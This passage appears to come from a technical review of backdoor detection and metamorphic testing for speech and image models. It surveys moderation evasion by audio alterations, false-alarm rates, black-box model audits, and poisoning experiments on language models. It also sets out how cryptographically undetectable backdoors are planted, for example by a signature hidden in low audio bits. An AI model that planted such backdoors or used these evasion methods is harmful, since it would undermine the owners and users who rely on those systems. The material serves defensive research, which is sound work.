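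In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind STEP, tested services that detect harmful speech. Their relation requires a clip labelled as abuse, pornography or spam to keep that label after an alteration. They derived 14 alterations from clips that real users had disguised to evade moderation. The average failure rates were 16.7% for Nextdata, 18.3% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% for Baidu, 38.6% for Gladia and 51.1% for Tencent. For an academic model, the paper gives two figures, 45.7% and 49.3%. The commercial figures are averages, although the abstract presents them as maximums, and some alterations caused far higher failure rates. The table gives the range over 12 combinations of commercial service and type of content.

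| Alteration | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evening out loud and quiet sounds | 0% | 9.3% |
| Added noise | 0% | 38.0% |
| Change of speed | 1.1% | 50.0% |
| Room echo | 3.3% | 91.7% |
| Ring modulation, which makes a voice metallic | 44.2% | 100% |

Noise, speed changes and room echo are also among STEP's alterations, although the moderation tests may have used harsher settings.

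Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, generated new speech instead of altering recordings. They used a speech synthesiser to vary the pronunciation of individual sounds in 100 sentences, while keeping the result natural and close to the original. The transcript should again stay the same, but for 98% of the sentences they found a version that the smallest Whisper model transcribed differently. For example, "This is a grand season for hikes on the road" became "This is a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road". Their tool searched for these failures, submitting about 5,000 versions of each sentence on average, so the 98% shows that a failure usually exists near an ordinary sentence, not that a speaker is likely to run into it.

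### Three causes of a violation

In these studies, a violation means either that the alteration damaged the content or that the model was too weak to handle it. When a tester is looking for backdoors, a violation can also mean that the alteration disabled a trigger. The output changes in all three cases, so the tester can't tell them apart from that change alone.

The generative study shows how different the first two causes can be. For comparison, Wilbrand Peña and colleagues repeated the search but blended each recording with random noise. This changed the transcript for 99% of the sentences, almost the same share as before. Ten listeners then rated sample clips from 1 to 5 for how coherent and meaningful the speech was. The noisy clips scored 1.33, the resynthesised ones 3.86 and the originals 4.01. Most failures with noise therefore came from ruined speech, while the resynthesised speech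 was still clear. However, the listeners did not write down what they heard. If the synthesiser did turn "hikes" into something like "heiks", Whisper's transcript was partly right.

A second system can also help a tester judge whether a transformation damaged the speech or the first system is just weak. *CrossASR++* (2021) uses the term differential testing for giving several recognisers the same input and comparing their outputs. If one of them still recognises the speech, the content probably survived. In the moderation study, a distortion effect made Baidu miss between 97.9% and 100% of harmful clips, while Nextdata, which also handles Chinese, missed at most 3.3%. The distortion had evidently left enough of the content for a better system to use.

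Liu and colleagues build this comparison into ASTER, which favours altered recordings that stay close to the original text but make the recognisers disagree. When they kept altered recordings at random instead, the average word error rate rose from 31.41% to 47.55%. Damaged audio could explain much of that increase.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also retrained an open moderation model on some of their altered clips. The model's failure rate on new abusive clips with ring modulation fell from 95% to 5%. The retrained model wrongly flagged at most 10% of harmless clips under any alteration, so it had not learned to flag everything. The harmful content must have survived the alteration, and the original model was too weak to detect it.

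Sometimes the relation itself is questionable. About 35% of the errors that Liu and colleagues categorised were repeated words or syllables, such as "HeHeHe plays for Pisa". If the speaker does repeat the word, a court reporter might want the repetition in the transcript, but a voice assistant should ignore it.

To tell a broken trigger from the other two causes, a tester would ideally know which output was wrong.

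| Cause | Can people understand the altered copy? | Do other models cope with it? | Which output is usually wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged content | No | Rarely | The one after the alteration |
| Weak model | Yes | Often | The one after the alteration |
| Broken trigger | Yes | Often | The one before the alteration |

A listener can often fill in the last column for a spoken command, but seldom for a speaker's identity or emotion. There is rarely a second model trained on the same list of speakers, either. An automatic detector must work without this information.

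### What a benign profile can correct

STEP compares each recording with a benign profile, the normal pattern of label flips in benign speech, because some violations are much more common than others. Suppose a harsh echo flips the labels of 40% of benign recordings and faint noise flips 2%. One suspicious recording flips only under the echo, and another flips only under the noise. Each has one violation, so a count can't distinguish them. A profile can in principle, because a flip under the noise is 20 times rarer in benign speech.

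Because each model has its own profile, the profile can also account for that model's weaknesses. If a command recogniser often fails in noise, its profile treats those failures as normal. This reduces false alarms but can also hide triggers, because a fragile trigger stands out less when the outputs for benign recordings often change too.

A profile describes only recordings like those used to make it. STEP's main test used read audiobooks for both the reference set and the benign test recordings. A detector trained on audiobooks might flag a phone call from a busy street even if it contains no trigger. *Back to Basics* (2026) found that noise, echo and other disturbances raised recognisers' error rates unevenly across languages and recording settings, and concluded that robustness in one setting can be a poor guide to behaviour in another. STEP's false-alarm rate could therefore be higher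 in use than in the experiment, unless the tester collects benign recordings from where the system will be used.

The profile also can't be used to identify the cause of an unusual result. The same three alterations might flip the model's output for both a mumbled word and a fragile trigger, and the detector would then give them the same score.

### What an alarm is worth

At STEP's average equal error rate of 4.54%, the detector catches 95.46% of triggered recordings and raises a false alarm on 4.54% of benign ones. If *p* is the share of recordings that carry a trigger, the share of alarms that are right is

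0.9546*p* ÷ [0.9546*p* + 0.0454(1 − *p*)].

The table applies this to a million recordings.

| Recordings with a trigger | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,546 | 44,946 | 17.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 45,395 | 0.2% |
| None | 0 | 45,400 | 0% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of a trigger by about 21. This is strong evidence, but when triggers are rare, it is not enough to conclude that one is present. The last row applies to every model without a backdoor, which presumably means most models.

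The tester could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms. If one recording in 10,000 carries a trigger, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be right, even if the detector caught every trigger. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 benign recordings with no alarms. A stricter threshold would also miss more triggers, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many STEP would still catch.

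Because false alarms are so common, the response to each alarm has to take little effort. A voice assistant could ask the speaker to repeat a command, and a bank could ask for a second proof of identity. If the repeated recording also raises an alarm, and the two results are independent, the chance of a trigger rises from 17.5% to about 82% in the first case and from 0.2% to about 4% in the second. In practice the results are not independent, because the same person is probably speaking into the same microphone in the same room, so a second alarm is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. A repeat without an alarm doesn't rule out a trigger in the first recording, since the attacker may have stopped playing it.

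Counting the alarms for each label may work better, because most of the backdoors described here send every triggered recording to one target. Suppose a million recordings are spread evenly over 251 speakers, and 100 of them carry a trigger for the same speaker. If false alarms are also spread evenly, each speaker's label will have about 181 of them. The target's label will have about 95 more alarms, roughly seven times the usual random variation of 13. The tester could notice this excess even though only 0.2% of alarms are correct. With ten triggered recordings instead of 100, the excess would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

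False alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across speakers. A speaker whom the model recognises poorly could have hundreds of extra alarms without any attack. The tester should therefore compare each label's alarm rate with the same label's rate on recordings known to be benign.

### Speakers whom a model recognises poorly

None of the speech-backdoor studies discussed here reports false alarms separately for different groups of speakers. Research on ordinary speech systems suggests that some people who stutter, or whose accents are rare in the reference set, would set off more alarms, but this is an inference.

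*Fairness Testing* (2022) describes *AequeVox*, a fairness test for recognisers that applies the same alteration to recordings of different groups and compares how much their error rates rise. The test found unfair results for non-native English speakers, women and speakers of Nigerian English on three commercial recognisers, according to *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022). Toussaint Hutiri and Ding found in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) that speaker verification, which is closer to STEP's main task, worked worst for women and for people from outside the United States. However, they compared accuracy, not how often an alteration changes the output.

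*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers. Of these, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest differences between accents on clean recordings. With added noise, its word error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. A test that looked for changed transcripts would probably have flagged more Indian-accented speakers than Canadian-accented ones.

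The group most affected can also depend on the alteration. Inserting silence lasting 75% of the recording's length lowered the largest Whisper model's error rate on Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5%, but raised it on accents from England from 7.7% to 30.4%. A tester therefore cannot assume that the speakers with the most errors on clean recordings will also have the most false alarms.

STEP's two branches may even give opposite results for the same speaker. If a model barely recognises a speaker, both gentle distortion and a second voice should flip the label more often than usual. The distortion branch would then rate the speaker as more suspicious, and the mixing branch would rate them as less suspicious. The overall effect depends on each branch's weight. A very distinctive voice could cause the opposite problem, because its label might survive mixing unusually well.

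An average false-alarm rate can hide such differences. Suppose 5% of benign recordings come from people with a rare accent, and the detector flags 20% of those recordings but only 3.7% of the rest. The overall rate is still about 4.5%, yet benign recordings from people with the rare accent are more than five times as likely to set off an alarm. An alarm is also weaker evidence of a trigger for this group. If the detector catches 95.46% of triggers in both groups, an alarm multiplies the odds of a trigger by about 5 for people with the rare accent and by about 26 for everyone else.

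Adding more of these speakers to the reference set would help only partly. Their flips would count as more normal, but a single threshold for everyone could then miss fragile triggers in other people's recordings. For a speaker identification system, the tester could instead alter the recordings already held for each person and compare a suspicious recording with the claimed speaker's own pattern of flips. This would need enough benign recordings of each person, and it would not work for a command recogniser that strangers use.

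## Testing a model with only clean recordings

A company that buys a speech model may want to check it for backdoors before anyone uses it. Wang and colleagues test recordings that may already contain a trigger, but an auditor with only clean recordings has to add the trigger, and ordinary alterations rarely produce one.

### Why altering clean recordings rarely helps

A metamorphic relation can fail only on the inputs the tester tries. A backdoored model behaves much like a normal one on a clean recording. If the altered copy has no trigger either, the model behaves normally on that too, and the flip rate doesn't help detect the backdoor. ROSA could find backdoors in ordinary programs because its fuzzer generated inputs that triggered them.

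Suppose the trigger is a steady 1 kHz tone. Filtering a clean recording, changing its speed or mixing in a second voice does not add such a tone. White noise contains some sound at 1 kHz, but probably too little to activate the backdoor. If the noise has a hundredth of the speech's power, spread evenly over frequencies up to 8 kHz, the 50 Hz band around the trigger has only 1/16,000 of the speech's power.

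The auditor could add tones to recordings of many different speakers and check whether the model changes all their labels to the same one. If the model responds to any tone within 25 Hz of the trigger, 160 tones would cover the whole range up to 8 kHz. Trying each on 20 recordings would take 3,200 queries. But this works only if the auditor has correctly guessed that the trigger is a tone, rather than a sound such as rain, and has chosen roughly the right loudness and length.

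Room echo is an exception, because an ordinary test alteration can resemble the trigger. In the TrojanRoom experiments, an echo from the wrong room still produced the attacker's label about 20% of the time on average. If an auditor added one room's echo to 200 clean recordings spread evenly over 100 speakers, about 40 might receive the same speaker's label, compared with the usual 2. The number would vary widely between rooms, and a model without a backdoor might also assign many recordings with heavy echo to one speaker. The auditor would therefore need to test echoes from several rooms and record the label each copy receives, because a flip rate does not show whether the flips are to the same label.

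If a model behaves normally on 3,000 randomly chosen recordings, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand such recordings would set off a backdoor. This limit does not apply to an attacker's recordings, because the attacker does not choose them at random.

### Judging the whole model

Some methods query a model to judge whether the model itself has a backdoor. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, search for a trigger that works. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, measure how well the model adapts to a new task. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, compare the model with models they trained. All three teams tested only image models, and the versions of the methods that produced their results need more than hard-label access.

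| Study | Output needed from the model | What else the auditor needs | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popovic and colleagues | Probabilities | About 32 clean pictures and a list of trigger types | Detected 74% to 100% of backdoored models, with false alarms on 0% to 4% of clean ones |
| Huang and colleagues | Probabilities | Some clean pictures, an unrelated dataset and about 20 reference models | Average AUROC of 100% on small photographs and 98.3% on traffic signs |
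| Berta and colleagues | Raw scores for each label | The full training data and recipe, and 28 reference models | Judged 26 to 28 of 28 models correctly on two sets of photographs |

DeBackdoor's list of trigger types includes a small patch, a faint overlay and a slight warping of the picture. For each type and each possible target label, the search starts with a random trigger, applies it to the clean pictures and scores how close they come to receiving the target label. It then changes the trigger slightly and keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger. This technique is called simulated annealing.

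The search needs probabilities to detect small improvements. Suppose a change to the trigger raises the target label's probability from 1% to 30%, while another label still has 60%. A tester who sees only labels would notice no progress. DeBackdoor's score does rise, because it averages

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*λd*))

over the pictures, where *d* is the target's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. The published details do not quite fit together. With the recommended *λ* of 0.6, this score cannot exceed about 65%, yet the paper reports scores above 99%. The code may use raw scores instead of probabilities.

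The search can detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact trigger. Some attacks gave every picture its own trigger, but the resulting models also responded to fixed triggers that nobody had deliberately planted. However, powerful triggers can fool clean models too. On 28-by-28-pixel pictures of digits, a 10-by-10-pixel patch was large enough to redraw the digit, and the AUROC fell to 90%. A speech version would need limits on the trigger's loudness and length. Otherwise, the search might find the spoken word "stop", which could make even a clean model output "stop" when played over any recording.

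Popovic and colleagues list speech as future work. Their main setting of 10,000 steps with 32 pictures takes at least 320,000 queries for each target label. At that rate, testing a model that identifies 251 speakers would take about 80 million queries for each type of trigger. Popovic and colleagues also compare their method to antivirus software, because the method may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a suitable template.

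Huang and colleagues test a model without guessing the trigger. They shrink pictures from an unrelated dataset, surround them with a border of adjustable noise, and tune the border until the suspect model classifies the new pictures as well as it can. Even after this tuning, backdoored models classify the pictures less accurately than clean models do. The researchers think this is because the target class borders on every other class inside the model, which makes it hard to match the old classes to new ones. The method works less well when the attacker sends each class to a different wrong label. For one attack that poisoned 5% of the training data, its AUROC was only 60.7%.

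Huang and colleagues also show why testing single inputs cannot replace testing the model. On a model with a simple patch backdoor, TeCo and SCALE-UP separated triggered pictures from benign ones with AUROCs of 81.1% and 78.8%. On a clean model, the AUROCs were 45.1% and 51.0% because the patch had no special effect. The researchers therefore recommend testing the model first and checking individual inputs only if it has a backdoor and the owner still has to use it.

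Berta and colleagues studied semantic backdoors, which respond to a kind of content instead of an added pattern. One of their models labelled pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model, specifying the training data and recipe. The authority also trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models of its own and uses them to set a threshold. It gives the same pictures to the ordered model and the clean models, then checks whether the ordered model's scores differ from the clean models' scores by more than that threshold.

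The results in the table come from clean test pictures, which contain no trigger. Berta and colleagues also ran SCALE-UP on clean test pictures and combined its scores to classify each model as backdoored or clean. This classified only 16 to 19 of the 28 models correctly, where guessing would average 14, even though they had chosen the threshold to suit those same models. Clean inputs can therefore contain evidence of a backdoor, but in this experiment comparing a model with other models revealed far more of it than comparing a picture with its altered copies.

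The method did less well on faces, a task closer to speaker identification, and correctly classified 21 of 28 models using test pictures. Its accuracy with test pictures also fell, to about 70%, when some of the backdoored models had been trained to imitate a clean model's scores. Using pictures generated from the suspect model's internal workings raised this to 84%, but a black-box auditor cannot make them. Even a correct verdict covers only the model that the authority ordered, so the provider could still put a backdoor in another customer's model.

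### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that no efficient algorithm can detect by querying the model. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

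The construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The trainer builds a signature checker into the model. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker chose, and otherwise it answers as usual.

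The attacker could hide the signature in the lowest bit of some samples in a recording, where nobody would hear it. A 512-bit signature would take up 512 samples, or 32 milliseconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second. If only one signature is valid for each recording, a random guess has about one chance in 10¹⁵⁴ of being right. The attacker can compute the correct bits from the secret key.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that without the key it is infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. So no metamorphic test that an auditor could run in a reasonable time can tell the two models apart, because the test would have to find such an input.

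The proof no longer applies once a tester has a triggered recording. Changing a single bit would usually invalidate the signature and return the label to normal, while the same change would almost never alter a benign recording's label. In the earlier notation, *s* is close to 0 and *c* is close to 100%, so an invariance relation exposes the trigger easily. The attacker can use error-correcting codes to make the trigger withstand small changes, but the tester can then try larger ones. Playing the recording through a loudspeaker would scramble its lowest bits, so the attacker would have to submit this trigger as a file.

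An expert who examined the model's code might notice the signature checker. But Goldwasser and colleagues describe another backdoor for a simple type of network with one hidden layer, and this one stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that set up the network. Hiding the backdoor relies on certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions being hard to solve, as does some modern encryption.

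### Whether poisoned data can plant such a backdoor

Both constructions require control of the training process or the finished model. Most of the speech attacks described here only poison the training data, and Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that mislabelled data cannot plant a backdoor with the same kind of protection.

Every backdoor has a rule that determines which inputs trigger it. If poisoning succeeds, the model has learned that rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule just as well. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's model will not learn it either, and the attack fails.

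Kaneko tested this argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number had a secret weight. A list was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

Under the easy rule, attacked models with 10,000 triggers in their training data distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy. Models that defenders trained on labelled examples reached 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both kinds of model stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the attacked models had memorised many of their training examples.

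The result assumes much more access than an auditor with clean recordings has. The defender has the model's weights, knows the training procedure and holds labelled examples of triggered inputs. The examples matter most, because the central proof involves rerunning the training on them and does not use the attacked model's weights. Kaneko also states that the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

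A trigger can be practically impossible to guess even if it is easy to learn from examples. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of 20 beeps, each at one of 16 pitches. Anyone with a hundred triggered recordings could work out the sequence, but an auditor with only clean recordings would have to search about 10²⁴ possibilities. The search would be practical only if partly correct sequences also affected the model's output, which is the kind of clue DeBackdoor uses.

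An auditor who has the weights may be able to generate the missing examples. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool to propose likely triggers from the attacked model's weights, then labelled them by checking how the model responded. These labels were as useful to the defender as the true ones when the trigger consisted of one or two secret strings, but when it required ten strings together, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

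### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An owner who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to avoid it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses random self-reduction, which replaces one question with several random ones whose answers determine the answer to the original.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers and keeps only the last two digits. An attacker has made it give the wrong answer to 27 + 45. The owner picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60 instead. The program returns 87 and 85, because −15 wraps round to 85. The owner then asks it to add these two results, and it returns 72, the correct answer to the original question. The attacker could not have prepared for these queries without knowing the random number.

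In the paper's version of this example, the program is wrong on a random 15% of its inputs. All three calls are right about 61% of the time, so the owner repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the majority answer. With 101 repeats, the chance of not getting a correct majority is about 1%.

Random self-reduction relies on the metamorphic relation that the direct answer to 27 + 45 should equal the answer built from the random queries. A metamorphic tester would compare the two answers and report a violation if they differed. In random self-reduction, the owner never gives the program the original question and so does not need to know whether the program would have answered it correctly.

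The random queries must be typical inputs, on which the model is usually right. Noisy copies of a suspicious input are not enough, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to everything near that input. Goldwasser and colleagues say this is why randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many noisy copies of an input, is not an effective defence against backdoors.

They extend random self-reduction to models that predict a number, in cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. They pick two random points on a straight line with the suspicious input, each of which is a typical input on its own. They use the model's answers at those points to estimate the correct answer for the suspicious input, and take the median of many estimates to limit the effect of corrupted answers. The basic version needs no labelled data, and the number of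 queries does not grow with the size of the input.

The drawback is that small errors grow. If an input consists of *n* numbers, the basic guarantee requires the model to be 20*n* times more accurate on most inputs than the final answer needs to be. For one second of raw audio at 16 kHz, that is a factor of 320,000. Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees, but a speech recogniser is none of these. No known formula can identify the word or speaker in one recording from a model's labels for unrelated recordings, so testers have to alter the suspicious recording itself.
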